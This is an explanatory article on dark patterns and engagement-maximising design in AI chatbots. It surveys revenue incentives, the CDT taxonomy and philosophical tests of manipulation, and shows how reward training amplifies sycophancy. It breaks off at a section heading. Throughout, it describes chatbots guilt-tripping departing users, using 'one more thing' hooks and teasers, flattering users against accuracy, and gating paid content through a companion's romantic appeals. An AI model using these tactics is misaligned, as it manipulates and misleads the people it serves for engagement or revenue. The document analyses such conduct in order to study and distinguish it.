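# Engagement-maximising design and dark patterns in AI chatbots, and how they are told apart from legitimate help

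## What dark patterns are and how chatbot products make money

A chatbot is a program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. Current chatbots run on large language models, systems that learn from large amounts of text and generate replies a fragment at a time. People use them to draft letters, study and get advice, and some use them for company. The firms that make them decide how warm the replies sound, what the program remembers and whether an answer ends with a question. Those decisions affect how long people stay, what they disclose and what they buy.

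A dark pattern, or deceptive pattern, is a design choice that steers users against their own intentions or interests, usually to the company's benefit. Engagement-maximising design is design or training meant to increase use, whether or not the user benefits. The two overlap, but either can occur without the other. A fee that appears only at the checkout is a dark pattern even if it shortens the visit. Making a chatbot better at algebra so that people use it more is not a dark pattern, because it doesn't trick anyone.

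Dark patterns are hard to tell apart from legitimate help largely because the same feature can both help users and keep them using the product. A chatbot that remembers a user's divorce can give better advice about it, but that memory can also make the user reluctant to switch to a competitor. A follow-up question may be one a good tutor would ask, or it may be a way to get the user to send another message.

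### The term and its tests

The term "dark patterns" comes from Harry Brignull, a user-experience designer with a doctorate in cognitive science. Brignull (2010), in *Dark Patterns*, observed that designers usually attribute bad design to laziness or error, and proposed the term for design that is carefully crafted, with a good grasp of psychology, to trick people. Brignull's first examples included budget airlines that added insurance to the customer's basket unasked and mailing lists that required a long-forgotten password to unsubscribe. Brignull excluded outright scams and focused on tricks in otherwise respectable products.

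*Dark Patterns* (Narayanan, Mathur and colleagues, 2020) cites two later cases that fit that description. TurboTax hid the free tax-filing service that the US government required it to offer, and Facebook asked for phone numbers as a security measure and then used them to target advertising. The vocabulary now appears in laws including the EU's Digital Services Act and the California Privacy Rights Act, according to *Dr Harry Brignull*, a biographical page on the Deceptive Patterns site. Brignull's *A primer on design industry terminology* notes that American lawyers are cautious about using "deceptive pattern" as a synonym for "dark pattern", because "deceptive" has a narrow technical meaning in US federal law.

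*Dark Patterns at Scale* (Mathur, Acar and colleagues, 2019) set out five attributes for recognising dark patterns more exactly than the word "tricks" allows. *What Makes a Dark Pattern… Dark?* (Mathur, Kshirsagar and Mayer, 2021) added a sixth, unequal treatment. One design can have several of these attributes at once.

| Attribute | What the design does | Example on a website |
|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric | Makes one choice harder or less visible than another | A large button accepts cookies; the refusal sits on a second page |
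| Covert | Hides the way it influences the user | A shop adds a poor-value option so that the one beside it looks like a bargain |
| Restrictive | Removes choices that users should have | A service takes sign-ups online but offers no way to cancel there |
| Deceptive | Creates a false belief | The countdown on a "limited" discount starts again when it reaches zero |
| Information-hiding | Conceals or delays what the user needs to know | Extra charges appear on the last page of the checkout |
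| Unequal treatment | Puts one group of users at a disadvantage | A game lets paying players skip stages that others must work through |

Some dark patterns involve no lie. In "confirmshaming", for example, the button that declines an offer is worded to make the user feel guilty, but the user can see what is going on. Mathur and colleagues do not count ordinary sales techniques, such as free returns and extra product photographs, because these do not subvert the buyer's decision. They found dark patterns on about 11% of some 11,000 shopping sites, which they call a lower bound because their software could read only text and looked at only a sample of pages.

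Researchers have never agreed on one definition of dark patterns. Mathur, Kshirsagar and Mayer compared 19 definitions and found that eight involve the designer's intent, four a benefit to the service and four a harm to users. The harm need not be financial. The types they reviewed include "temporal" patterns in mobile apps, which leave people feeling that they have wasted their time. The lack of an agreed definition and the range of possible harms both matter more for chatbots than they did for shops.

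### Two kinds of product

A general-purpose assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a chatbot offered for many tasks. A companion chatbot, such as Replika or the characters on Character.AI, is offered as a friend, partner or fictional figure with whom the user has a continuing relationship. Companion makers sell that relationship, whereas a relationship with an assistant may develop while the user is doing other things with it. *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026), a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a non-profit in Washington, reproduces a Replika screen advertising "a companion that truly cares".

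General-purpose assistants are becoming harder to distinguish from companion apps. Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*, reports OpenAI data in which work fell from 51.6% to 32.2% of consumer requests to ChatGPT. The remaining two thirds or so includes recipes and homework as well as heartbreak, so people do not necessarily treat ChatGPT as a companion, but the figure does show that a rule or study limited to companion apps would miss a great deal of personal conversation.

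### What pays, and what companies count

OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) lists four sources of income: advertising, consumer subscriptions, products for businesses, and usage-based APIs, which let other developers build on OpenAI's models and pay for the amount they use. Companion apps also make money from in-app purchases. These sources create different incentives, so a chatbot company does not necessarily want the longest possible conversation.

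Under a flat monthly subscription, the company pays for the computing power behind every reply, while the subscriber pays nothing extra. If the monthly price is p, each message costs the company c, and a subscriber sends n messages a month, the company keeps p − cn a month from that subscriber. If a share d of subscribers leaves each month (the churn), the average subscriber stays about 1/d months, so a new subscriber is worth roughly (p − cn)/d.

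In an invented example, a subscriber pays $20 a month and sends 500 messages, each costing the company one cent, so the company keeps $15 a month. If monthly churn, the share of subscribers who cancel each month, is 10%, a subscriber is worth $150 on average. If use rises to 600 messages and churn stays at 10%, that value drops to $140. But if people who chat more also cancel less, and churn falls to 8%, the value rises to $175. The company comes out ahead on the extra messages once churn falls below about 9.3%. A subscription business therefore has a strong reason to want users to form a habit, but no reason to want long conversations for their own sake. It can build that habit by being useful, though daily rewards and emotional attachment may reduce churn just as much.

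Without advertising, free users bring in no revenue and still cost money. A company can try to turn them into subscribers, and heavy use helps because heavy users are the ones who run into the limits. Joshi and colleagues describe ChatGPT showing a countdown of the user's remaining messages with its better model, next to an invitation to upgrade "to keep the conversation going".

Advertising gives a chatbot company more places to show ads the longer people use its product, so longer use is profitable whenever the ad income from a message exceeds its computing cost. In January 2026, OpenAI announced ads on the free tier and the $8 Go tier, in return for "fewer usage limits", and kept them off the more expensive plans (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT*). By early December, ads were bringing in money at a rate of $3 billion a year, according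 to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026), although that rate followed a Cyber Monday spike and had been $2 billion before the holidays.

Some minutes of conversation are worth more to advertisers than others. OpenAI argues in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* that relevant options have real value when people are close to a decision. If so, five minutes about choosing a mattress should earn more than an hour of small talk, and a chatbot company that sells ads has at least as much incentive to move conversations toward purchases as to lengthen them.

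Companies that sell in-app purchases benefit when users grow attached to a chatbot and visit it often. Replika rewards users for logging in on consecutive days, and they can spend the rewards on clothes, furniture or a changed personality for the companion. Users who don't care about the character have little reason to buy it clothes. With a usage-based API, the model's owner earns money on every message and the developer who built the app pays for it, so their incentives differ.

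Companies therefore count messages, minutes per session, and daily, weekly and monthly active users, meaning people who used the product at least once in the period. They also track retention, the share of users who come back after a given time. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) rejects time spent and clicks as measures of success, but says the company does pay attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that the product is useful.

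Measuring whether users return fits how subscriptions make money, and it is better than measuring minutes. But it doesn't distinguish users who return because last night's advice was good from those who return because they now struggle to get through an evening without the chatbot. The statement also dates from about six months before ChatGPT carried any ads, when OpenAI had less to gain from additional messages.

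OODA Loop's *Frontier AI Lab Dynamics* describes companies that win customers at subsidised prices, and gives a projection that OpenAI will burn $14 billion in 2026. None of the large developers is simply profiting from its users. A company that loses money on heavy users has a reason to limit their use, but it also has to persuade investors, and a growing count of active users is one of the easier things to show them.

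### Why a conversation differs from a page of buttons

A shopping site influences customers through its layout. Someone chose the colour of the button, most visitors see the same one, and an inspector can photograph it. This let Mathur and colleagues survey thousands of shops automatically. Their program simulated a purchase, collected the text along the way and grouped similar phrases for experts to judge.

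Chatbots have buttons too, but they influence users mostly through text generated in response to what each user writes. That text depends on the model's training data, later training toward particular goals, the company's standing instructions to the model and everything the user has said so far. The same question may get different answers, even when the same person asks it twice. An auditor who finds one manipulative reply therefore needs many more trials to learn how often the system produces it.

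The old attributes of dark patterns also fit chatbots less well. Mathur and colleagues limited asymmetry to explicit choices in the interface, and a conversation offers few of those. For example, a chatbot might show an intriguing half-sentence to a user who is about to say goodnight, but the user isn't choosing between two unequal buttons.

A chatbot can write a sentence that keeps someone up until two in the morning without anyone at the company having written or foreseen it. Training can produce such behaviour as a by-product. The best-known case is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when that makes its answers less accurate. A definition of dark patterns that requires a designer to intend manipulation would exclude all of this. Joshi and colleagues don't require intent and instead judge a pattern from the user's perspective.

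This seems the right choice for describing what happens to users, though it leaves open how much blame the company deserves. But they do not excuse companies. Platforms differ in the patterns they show, which suggests design decisions underlie them, and developers can tune a model for continued interaction or a particular tone.

Generated text can also help users against dark patterns, which a pre-ticked box can hardly do. Zinke-Wehlmann (2026) asks how conversational agents both add to dark patterns and mitigate them.

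### The CDT taxonomy

The CDT report of May 2026 is the fullest attempt so far to apply the older vocabulary of dark patterns to chatbots. In it, Joshi and colleagues sort 37 patterns into five families. The first, data and memory exploitation, covers designs that extract or keep more personal information than users expect. For example, when the researchers told Meta AI that they had a secret and asked it to promise not to tell anyone, it replied "Cross my heart, won't tell a soul", although people at the company may be able to read such chats.

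The second family is informationally misleading design. For example, ChatGPT's reminder to take a break shows "keep chatting" in a bold black box, while the option to leave is plain text reading "This was helpful". The third family, on user autonomy and engagement, includes replies that end in a teaser, where ChatGPT offers to reveal something if the user wants to hear it. Another family, false social and emotional connection, includes companions that claim to have watched a film and discuss what they liked about it. The last family is coercive monetisation. In an example from a 2024 complaint against Replika, a user received blurred "romantic selfies", could not open them without paying, and was told that "maybe someday we'll upgrade to the pro version together".

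These examples are illustrations. The researchers gathered hundreds of patterns already described in games, shops and social media, kept those that could apply to chatbots, and then looked for cases. They did not sample conversations or count anything, so the taxonomy has no equivalent of the 11% figure for shopping sites. Some entries are warnings about the future. The researchers had no evidence of companies targeting users at vulnerable moments, and had not yet seen a chatbot demand payment to avoid a loss, such as the deletion of its memories. 404 Media's *New Study Reveals the Manipulative ‘Dark Patterns’ of AI Chatbots* introduced the work as research into how chatbots "prey on people's emotions", which makes it sound more like a measurement than it is.

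The list is also very broad. It includes hallucinations, the false statements that models produce with confidence, although it is hard to see what a company gains from most of them. Under "safety blackmail", it includes an exchange that many patients would consider good service. After general questions about lab results, ChatGPT offered to help interpret the user's own report and advised leaving out the name and ID number.

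Joshi and colleagues hold that companies should never use guilt to play on users' emotions, target users when they are vulnerable or get them to buy things without noticing. They accept that other patterns may be harmless or even welcome until a company combines them. For instance, a user may seek out an attachment to a chatbot, and the company may then use that attachment to sell them something.

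## Ethical tests for telling help and persuasion from manipulation

Joshi and colleagues object to a company exploiting a user's attachment to a chatbot, not to the attachment itself. Applying that distinction to a particular message requires an account of manipulation, which is roughly influence that bypasses a person's judgement instead of informing it. Philosophers have proposed several accounts, and whether some ordinary chatbot messages count as manipulative depends on which one is used.

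The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) opens with an example in which Irving wants Tonya to change her plans but has run out of good arguments. He might charm her, nag her, make her feel guilty, exaggerate the benefits of his option or sulk until she gives in. A companion chatbot can use all of these tactics in text. Philosophers usually contrast them with rational persuasion, which gives people reasons to weigh, and with coercion, which leaves people no acceptable alternative.

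Whether an influence is manipulative is a separate question from whether it is wrong. Few philosophers think manipulation is always wrong on balance. For example, an interrogator who tricks a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is hidden manipulates the terrorist but seems justified. A chatbot message can therefore be manipulative and still defensible, although the chatbot's maker then owes users a justification.

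### Hidden influence

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which affects people's decisions in a way they are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. People who notice an influence can weigh it, resist it or go along with it, but they cannot do so when it is hidden. The definition fits a chatbot whose maker has trained it, without telling users, to favour replies that draw another message. Users see a friendly question but cannot see why the chatbot asks so many.

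Open guilt trips are the standard counterexample to the view that manipulation must be hidden. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, retells a case from the philosopher Anne Barnhill in which a father keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be "sick with fear" if she visits New York. She feels so guilty that she cancels the trip. The pressure is open, yet most people would call it manipulative. Klenk adds the case of a marketing expert who sees more and more ads for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows exactly how the targeting works, but the ads still unsettle her view about having children.

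Defenders of the hidden-influence view can reply that these cases are not manipulation. If the daughter could not resist the pressure, her father coerced her. If she could have resisted but gave in, she made her own decision, though for a bad reason. By the same reasoning, an app that automatically queues a driver's next trip does not manipulate the driver, because the driver can see the queue, though the app may be objectionable on other grounds.

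That reply has a serious drawback for companion chatbots. Many users know that they are talking to a program and that the company behind it wants them to stay, so a companion's open plea not to leave would not count as manipulation.

Klenk also objects that, under this definition, whether conduct counts as manipulation depends on how alert the target is. If a car buyer sees through a salesman's appeal to pride, the salesman hasn't manipulated him, even if the same appeal manipulated the last customer. Governments that accept the definition might conclude that they should educate users instead of restraining companies. The definition could instead count attempts to hide an influence, whether or not they succeed. Susser and colleagues reject this change, but it seems better for judging a product, since a company sends the same messages to users who see through them and users who don't.

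### Influence that works through a mistake

The older idea that manipulation bypasses reason is either too narrow or too broad, depending on how it is read. Taken literally, it covers subliminal advertising and hypnosis, at least as films portray them, but none of Irving's tactics, because Tonya still deliberates. If it means any influence that is not rational, it also covers dressing up for a job interview and graphic warnings about texting while driving, both of which work on the emotions.

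In *Manipulative Actions* (1996), as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robert Noggle proposes that there are ideals for beliefs, desires and emotions, and that a manipulator tries to make another person's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of those ideals. A belief should be true, an emotion should suit the situation, and attention should go to what matters for the choice. Emotional appeals are therefore acceptable when the emotion is warranted. A chatbot that conveys alarm about a user's chest pain produces a fitting emotion, whereas one that makes a user feel guilty for going to bed does not.

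Nagging is harder for this account to explain. A teenager who pesters a parent for a phone wears the parent down without creating a false belief or a misplaced emotion. In a 2025 book, Noggle argues that such pressure works by getting people to act against their better judgement, which philosophers call akrasia. On this view, trickery and pressure both work by inducing a mistake. Critics doubt that manipulative pressure always operates through akrasia, since a parent might sensibly decide that buying the phone is worth it to end the pestering.

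The revised account suits engagement-maximising design unusually well, whatever its general merits. Someone who meant to sleep at eleven but is still chatting at one may believe nothing false. The problem is that they stayed against their own judgement, and a series of tempting, half-finished replies may have contributed to that.

Philosophers also disagree about who sets the ideals. In Noggle's 1996 version, the manipulator tries to induce a mental state that the manipulator regards as faulty. Others, including Jason Hanna, hold that the state must in fact be faulty. The second version is much easier to apply to a chatbot, because nobody has to establish what the model regards as a fitting emotion.

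The philosopher Massimo Renzo adds that manipulators often depend on their target's good reasoning. The encyclopedia quotes his view that the manipulator co-opts people's capacity to act on reasons and turns it against them. For example, a user who thinks "my companion is upset, and I shouldn't leave an upset friend" is reasoning well from a false premise. Considerate users may therefore be at particular risk from a program that claims to have feelings, but this is a guess about psychology that the philosophy can't establish.

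### Carelessness about reasons

Klenk moves attention from the target to the manipulator. In Klenk's definition, M aims to manipulate S if and only if two things hold:

1. M aims for S to do, think or feel something, b, by means of some method m.
2. M disregards whether m reveals to S any reasons that S may have for b.

The second condition concerns the method. A parent may know that a toddler has reason to put on a coat and still use whatever trick works to get the coat on. Klenk counts that as manipulation but suspects it is often permissible.

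Klenk's example is a meditation app that sends reminders. The reminders are not manipulative if the designers chose them because they show users a reason to meditate, but they are manipulative if the designers wanted more engagement and would have sent them whether or not they showed anyone a reason. So the relevant evidence is how the company makes its decisions. An A/B test, in which a company gives randomly chosen users different versions and compares what they do, looks manipulative by this test if the company keeps whichever version brings more people back, because it can do so without asking why they came back.

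The main objection to this definition is that it is too broad. Most sellers care whether customers buy, not whether the sales pitch reveals the customers' reasons, so much ordinary commerce would count as manipulative. Klenk accepts this and denies that it is a problem, because "manipulative" in this usage describes conduct without condemning it. That is consistent, but it leaves the hardest task, separating acceptable sales messages from unacceptable ones, to a second theory.

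In 2021, Klenk also doubted that machines could aim to reveal reasons, since most could not grasp even cause and effect. That doubt is less convincing now that chatbots can give lengthy reasons for almost anything. A remaining question is whether their training favoured replies that inform people or replies that get a result.

### Respect for reflective choice

In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2016), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls an attempt to influence people manipulative when it does not "sufficiently engage or appeal to" their ability to think a choice through. Such influence fails to respect people's autonomy and dignity. It may also leave them worse off, since their choices may serve the manipulator's welfare instead of their own. In the American Academy of Sciences and Letters' *Conversation with Academy Member Cass Sunstein* (2026), Sunstein observes that people can be manipulated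 into spending hours on social media and into giving up time and money.

Klenk replies that plenty of harmless influence makes no attempt to engage reflection. A chatbot that tells a panicking user to breathe out slowly is not inviting deliberation, and the user would be worse off if it did. Sunstein can answer that the word "sufficiently" in his definition allows for this, because very little deliberation is enough in a panic. But then, Klenk argues, the definition depends on an unstated theory of how people ought to influence one another, which readers wanted the definition to supply.

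Sunstein (2025) words the test slightly differently in *Defining Manipulation*, saying that manipulation "does not respect its victim's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice". This seems to help with the panic case, since calming someone down respects their ability to choose and may restore it. The idea is still inexact, and Sunstein does not claim that any single definition covers everything. According to the encyclopedia, he thinks an approximate definition is good enough for a legal right against manipulation if it picks out the practices governments should regulate.

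Some philosophers doubt that a complete definition of manipulation exists. Shlomo Cohen treats it as a cluster of features, such as exploiting weaknesses and lacking transparency, none of them essential. For applied ethics, Barnhill recommends finding the particular feature that prompts the complaint and asking whether influence of that sort is a problem. This is probably the most useful advice in this literature for a chatbot company that has to decide quickly whether to ship a new notification.

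### Criteria for AI systems

AI researchers need criteria they can measure, or at least look for. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) draws four from the philosophical literature: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. It does not combine them into a single definition, because each has its own problems.

An incentive exists when a behaviour increases the reward that a system receives in training. Researchers can draw this as a causal diagram. Write a for a chatbot's reply, s for the user's state (mood, beliefs, habits) and r for the reward, with t marking the turn in the conversation. If training adds up rewards over many turns, there is a path from the present reply through the user's later state to a later reward:

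a(t) → s(t+k) → r(t+k)

If training counts later rewards, the system can gain by changing the user, for instance by making the user more attached. Counting only r(t), the reward for the present reply, removes that incentive, though a flattering reply can still get a good rating. Carroll and colleagues warn that a long-term incentive can return even so. In their example of recommender systems, developers who repeatedly retrain and adjust a system may favour strategies that raise long-term profit, even if each round of training looks only at short-term results. Even when manipulation would increase its reward, a system may not have learned to manipulate.

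Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues, like Susser's group but unlike Klenk, think it is probably necessary for manipulation. However, it is unclear what users would have to know. They might be unaware of how the system was trained, how it chooses a reply or even that a system is operating. Asking users is not a simple solution, because a question about whether the chatbot changed their mind may prompt them to say yes.

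*Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) treats covertness as a good proxy for manipulation, but one that can backfire when regulators rely on it alone. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) still builds on covertness. It defines AI manipulation as secretly influencing what users believe, feel or decide in service of a goal they cannot see, and tests an interface that discloses the manipulation. An awkward consequence of such a definition is that a company could stop manipulating users by announcing its goal, even if its chatbot's replies stayed the same.

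Harm is harder to judge than it seems. In one definition that Carroll and colleagues review, an action harms a person if that person would have been better off without it. To apply this definition, someone has to judge what would have happened otherwise. A lonely user who spends two hours with a companion chatbot might otherwise have phoned a friend, or might have watched television alone. Someone also has to decide which changes in a person are bad, and people will disagree about that for political as well as factual reasons.

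Google DeepMind researchers made a simpler distinction in a 2024 paper on persuasive generative AI. Rational persuasion relies on relevant facts, sound reasoning and trustworthy evidence, while manipulative persuasion exploits biases or misrepresents information. An auditor can often apply this distinction to a transcript, but it works less well on messages that give no argument and exploit no obvious bias, which make up much of a friendly conversation.

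### Why intent is hard to apply to a trained model

People who speak of manipulation usually assume a manipulator who wants something. When training leads a chatbot to say something manipulative that nobody at the company wrote or foresaw, it is unclear whose intention counts.

Carroll and colleagues say that a system has intent if it "can be understood as engaging in a reasoning or planning process" about how a behaviour affects some objective. They stress that this is not a statement about the system's inner life or moral status, and that it does not excuse the designers. One formal version, from Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner, roughly requires that the system performed the action, had alternatives, and rated the action at least as good as any of them by its own model of the world and utility function.

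A language model has no utility function that an investigator can look up, and its model of the world, if it has one, is spread across billions of parameters. Its training reward is on record, but a trained system does not necessarily pursue the reward it was trained on. Some manipulative lines may not come from any reward. For example, a model trained on novels in which characters beg their lovers to stay can reproduce that pattern.

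Dropping intent altogether creates a different problem. A system that tries out replies at random will sometimes produce a covert and harmful one that earns a reward. Carroll and colleagues think a definition that counts this as manipulation is too lax, since the system does not do it consistently.

Legal tests often depend on a person's state of mind, but moral philosophy offers looser standards. Marcia Baron argues that a human manipulator need only aim to get someone to do something and be reckless about the means, and need not be aware of having that aim. The encyclopedia sets out several ways to extend such ideas to algorithms. One could say that manipulation needs no intention, that software without intentions cannot manipulate, that software does something similar to manipulation, or that the fault lies with designers who did not take enough care to prevent it.

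The last option looks the most workable for a commercial product. A company can run a conversation thousands of times before release and count how often the chatbot pleads with users to stay. A company that never checked was careless, and we can judge that without settling questions about the model's intent.

Behavioural tests can still narrow down the model's own intent. Carroll and colleagues cite a proposal to change how a system's actions affect the world and see whether its behaviour adapts. An auditor might compare a chatbot trained with a reward for keeping the user with a version trained without one. If pleas to stay appear only in the rewarded version, the reward produced them. If they appear equally often in both, they more likely come from imitating human writing, though the user receives the same plea either way.

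### Reflective endorsement

Another test, reflective endorsement, relies on the user's judgement rather than the mechanism of influence. An influence is acceptable if users who saw it and the time they spent clearly would approve of both. Carroll and colleagues describe a practical version for social media, in which a platform could ask people how much time they want to spend on it next month, take the answer into account, and ask afterwards whether they approve of any change in themselves.

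Asking whether users endorse a chatbot's influence has an advantage over counting minutes, because three hours of chat may be what a novelist wanted but not what a student with an exam wanted. Users can even endorse influence that other tests would flag, as when someone tells a fitness chatbot to shame them out of bed at six.

Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026), in *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, came close to running this test. They built a companion called Day and gave it conversational goals that users did not know about. Over a month, 22 adults talked to it for about 75 hours in total. The researchers then interviewed them and revealed the profiles Day had built of them, its strategies and its goal for each conversation. Some participants felt empowered by the disclosure, while others were disenchanted to see how Day worked. Even before the disclosure, Day's persistent questions about feelings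 had made some participants feel pushed.

Users who clearly saw the same kind of influence reached different verdicts on it, so a designer cannot assume that there is one answer to what "the user" would endorse. That disagreement matters more than the exact proportions, which a study of 22 people cannot establish. The participants also averaged only about three and a half hours of use each over the month, and Day had nothing to sell them. Yun and colleagues recommend showing users the chatbot's initiative and memory when they ask, so that people can choose how much they want to know about how it works.

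Another difficulty is when to ask users. After six months with a companion chatbot, a user may endorse the relationship because it has changed them. Asking beforehand avoids that problem, but the user doesn't yet know what the experience is like. Companies could ask at both points and look more closely if the answers differ a lot.

The most serious objection is paternalism. Few people see an influence with perfect clarity, so somebody has to decide what they would think if they did. A company or regulator can easily substitute its own preferences for the user's. An adult who enjoys talking to a companion chatbot until midnight may then find that it ends the conversation at ten, because someone else has decided that a wiser version of them would want it to. Renzo's point about well-meant manipulation also applies here, since steering people toward their own goals still denies them the choice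 of whether and how to pursue those goals. The encyclopedia also reports Sarah Skwire's criticism of two economists' work on manipulative selling. Skwire suspects that they call sales practices manipulative because consumers end up making choices that the economists consider irrational.

The objection is strong against relying on what an imagined user would want, but much weaker against asking the actual user. A chatbot that asks someone on Monday when they want to stop, and reminds them at that hour on Tuesday, doesn't override their choices, especially if they can dismiss the reminder. Some people will still sincerely say they want to use the chatbot less and then choose to use it more. Both are their own judgements, and asking them doesn't settle which one a company should serve. Carroll and colleagues add that platforms' interests directly conflict with some of these stated preferences,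 which is a good reason not to let platforms interpret them alone.

### What developers have put in writing

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave, comes close to adopting the reflective endorsement test. It treats reliance on Claude as acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection, as when someone wants working code and not a lesson in programming. It says Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about us is, and that we return to such a person because they add value, not out of compulsion. It also includes a version of the hidden-influence test, under which it is a warning sign if Claude is influencing someone in a way it would not be comfortable disclosing.

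The late-2025 version of OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, barred the assistant from pursuing revenue or upselling for OpenAI as a goal in itself and instructed it to support users' relationships with other people. OpenAI's August 2025 statement rejects time spent as a measure of success and puts more weight on whether users leave having done what they came to do. This standard is sensible for a tax question but gives less guidance when someone came for company, because there is no obvious point at which they have finished.

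These are commitments that a company can be held to, but they aren't evidence of how its chatbot behaves. They also mainly cover the model's replies. Upgrade panels and notification schedules are ordinary product decisions, and they may not meet the written standards even when the model follows them perfectly.

### Five messages, seven tests

The tests are easiest to compare on particular messages. Suppose that the following five appear in different products:

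- A language tutor sends a reminder to practise, at a time the user chose.
- An assistant gives a complete answer about removing a wine stain, then asks whether the user would like to know about other stains. The company kept this habit because it increases the number of messages.
- A user says goodnight, and the chatbot replies, "Before you go, one more thing", without saying what the thing is.
- A companion tells a departing user that it is hurt.
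- A user reaches a daily limit, and the app accurately states the price of a plan with a higher one.

The verdicts below are applications of the tests to these invented cases, not findings about real products.

| Test | Tutor's reminder | Follow-up question | "One more thing" | Claim to be hurt | Upgrade offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Passes | Doubtful: its purpose is out of sight | Doubtful: the pull is obvious, the purpose less so | Passes if the user sees it as a tactic; otherwise fails | Passes |
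| Induced mistake (Noggle) | Passes | Passes | Fails if it keeps users up against their own judgement | Fails: the guilt is unwarranted | Passes |
| Careless influence (Klenk) | Depends on why the company sends it | Fails | Fails | Fails | Probably fails, like most selling |
| Reflective choice (Sunstein) | Passes | Passes: easy to weigh and ignore | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Four criteria (Carroll and colleagues) | Incentive; not covert; little harm | Incentive; partly covert; little harm | Incentive; partly covert; lost time or sleep | Incentive; covert for some; possible distress | Incentive; open intent; not covert; cost if unneeded |
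| Rational or manipulative (Google DeepMind) | Rational if it gives a reason | Neither | Manipulative: exploits curiosity | Manipulative: misrepresents | Rational |
| Reflective endorsement | Passes: the user asked for it | Varies by user | Fails for most, unless the thing matters | Fails for many; some want the fiction | Passes for most |

A companion chatbot's claim to be hurt when the user leaves does worst on these tests. The main defence is that the user knows what is going on. That defence is fair when the user treats the companion as a character in a story and wants the character to mind when they leave. But the same message produces unwarranted guilt in a user who believes it, and a company that sends it to everyone will reach both kinds of user.

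Researchers have run experiments to measure the effects of farewell hooks, such as a chatbot saying "one more thing" when a user tries to leave. Whether the user would be glad to have stayed depends heavily on what the chatbot says next. Almost anyone would be glad to have stayed to learn that their flight leaves from a different airport, but a helpful chatbot would name the airport immediately instead of using a hook.

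The tests differ most on the follow-up question. Noggle's account finds nothing wrong with it, since the user ends up with no false belief and can easily stop reading. Klenk's account counts it as manipulative because the company kept it to raise an engagement metric. Both seem partly right. One such question is trivial, but asking one in every conversation, with millions of users, takes up a great deal of time that people did not mean to spend. None of the philosophical tests deals well with small influences that add up.

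The upgrade offer can be judged partly by what the company gains from it. Lewis and Vassileva, in *Seeing in the Dark*, compare two interruptions that look alike. GitLab, a service for storing code, asks users to confirm before they delete a branch, which protects them and earns GitLab nothing. The dating app Hinge interrupts users who send a "like" and suggests a "rose" instead, which does the same thing and costs more. Lewis and Vassileva propose asking whether a design is meant to get the user's money, data or attention. The upgrade offer openly asks for money, but it becomes much harder to defend if the company sets the limit so that users tend to reach it in the middle of a distressing conversation.

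Two companies could send the same tutor's reminder for different reasons, one because learners who practise on schedule remember more, and the other because the reminder raises its count of daily users. In Klenk's terms, only the second company manipulates anyone. An investigator could not tell the two apart from the wording, and would need to see what each company measured when it decided to keep the reminder, and whether it still sends the reminder to people who have stopped learning anything.

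## How training on approval and usage changes what a chatbot says

What a company measures also shapes a chatbot's replies through training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the usual sequence. The model first learns from good example replies. Then, in reinforcement learning, it writes its own replies, a scoring system rates them, and each update makes high-scoring replies more likely. The score, or reward, can combine many signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

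### From ratings to replies

People can't rate every reply a model writes in training, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict their ratings. Usually people compare two replies to the same prompt and pick one. In the standard (Bradley-Terry) version, the probability that people prefer reply y to reply z is σ(r(y) − r(z)), where r is the reward model's score and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). If y scores one point higher than z, people would choose y about 73% of the time. A user's thumbs-up, heart or next message can also serve as a rating, even if the user didn't mean it as one.

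Developers can use the scores to change the model through fine-tuning or to select among the replies it drafts. In an idealised form of fine-tuning, a reply's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(βr), where r is the reply's score and β sets how strongly training favours high-scoring replies. Best-of-N selection works without changing the model. The chatbot drafts N replies, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one.

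Either method can quickly turn a less common behaviour into the usual one. Suppose a model agrees with a user's mistaken belief in 30% of its replies and corrects it in the other 70%, and the reward model gives agreeing replies one extra point. Fine-tuning with β = 1 raises the share of agreeing replies to about 54%. If agreeing replies always score higher, picking the best of four drafts raises the share to 76%, because the user gets a correction only when all four drafts contain one.

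To test whether real reward models favour agreement, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, added a user's wrong guess to factual questions and had a model write 64 replies endorsing the guess and 64 correcting it. Publicly available reward models gave the endorsing replies a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Picking the highest-scoring reply from a larger set of candidates made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on prompts where corrections scored higher.

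On most of these questions, then, training on human ratings pushed answers toward the truth. But a company releases one model for all prompts, and the fully trained model that Shapira and colleagues checked was more sycophantic overall than the version it started from. They show mathematically that the effect nearly vanishes when a model is already confident of its answer regardless of what the user believes. Sycophancy should therefore grow most where the model is unsure. That probably includes much personal advice, although their experiments covered only questions with known answers.

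Shapira and colleagues conjecture that rewards become more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the reply, since that person may share a mistaken belief in the prompt. They did not test this, but every thumbs-up in a chat app comes from the person who wrote the prompt. To reduce sycophancy, the researchers propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a reply endorses a false belief. This requires software that can recognise such endorsement, which is difficult when a user only hints at the belief.

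### An invented example with further messages

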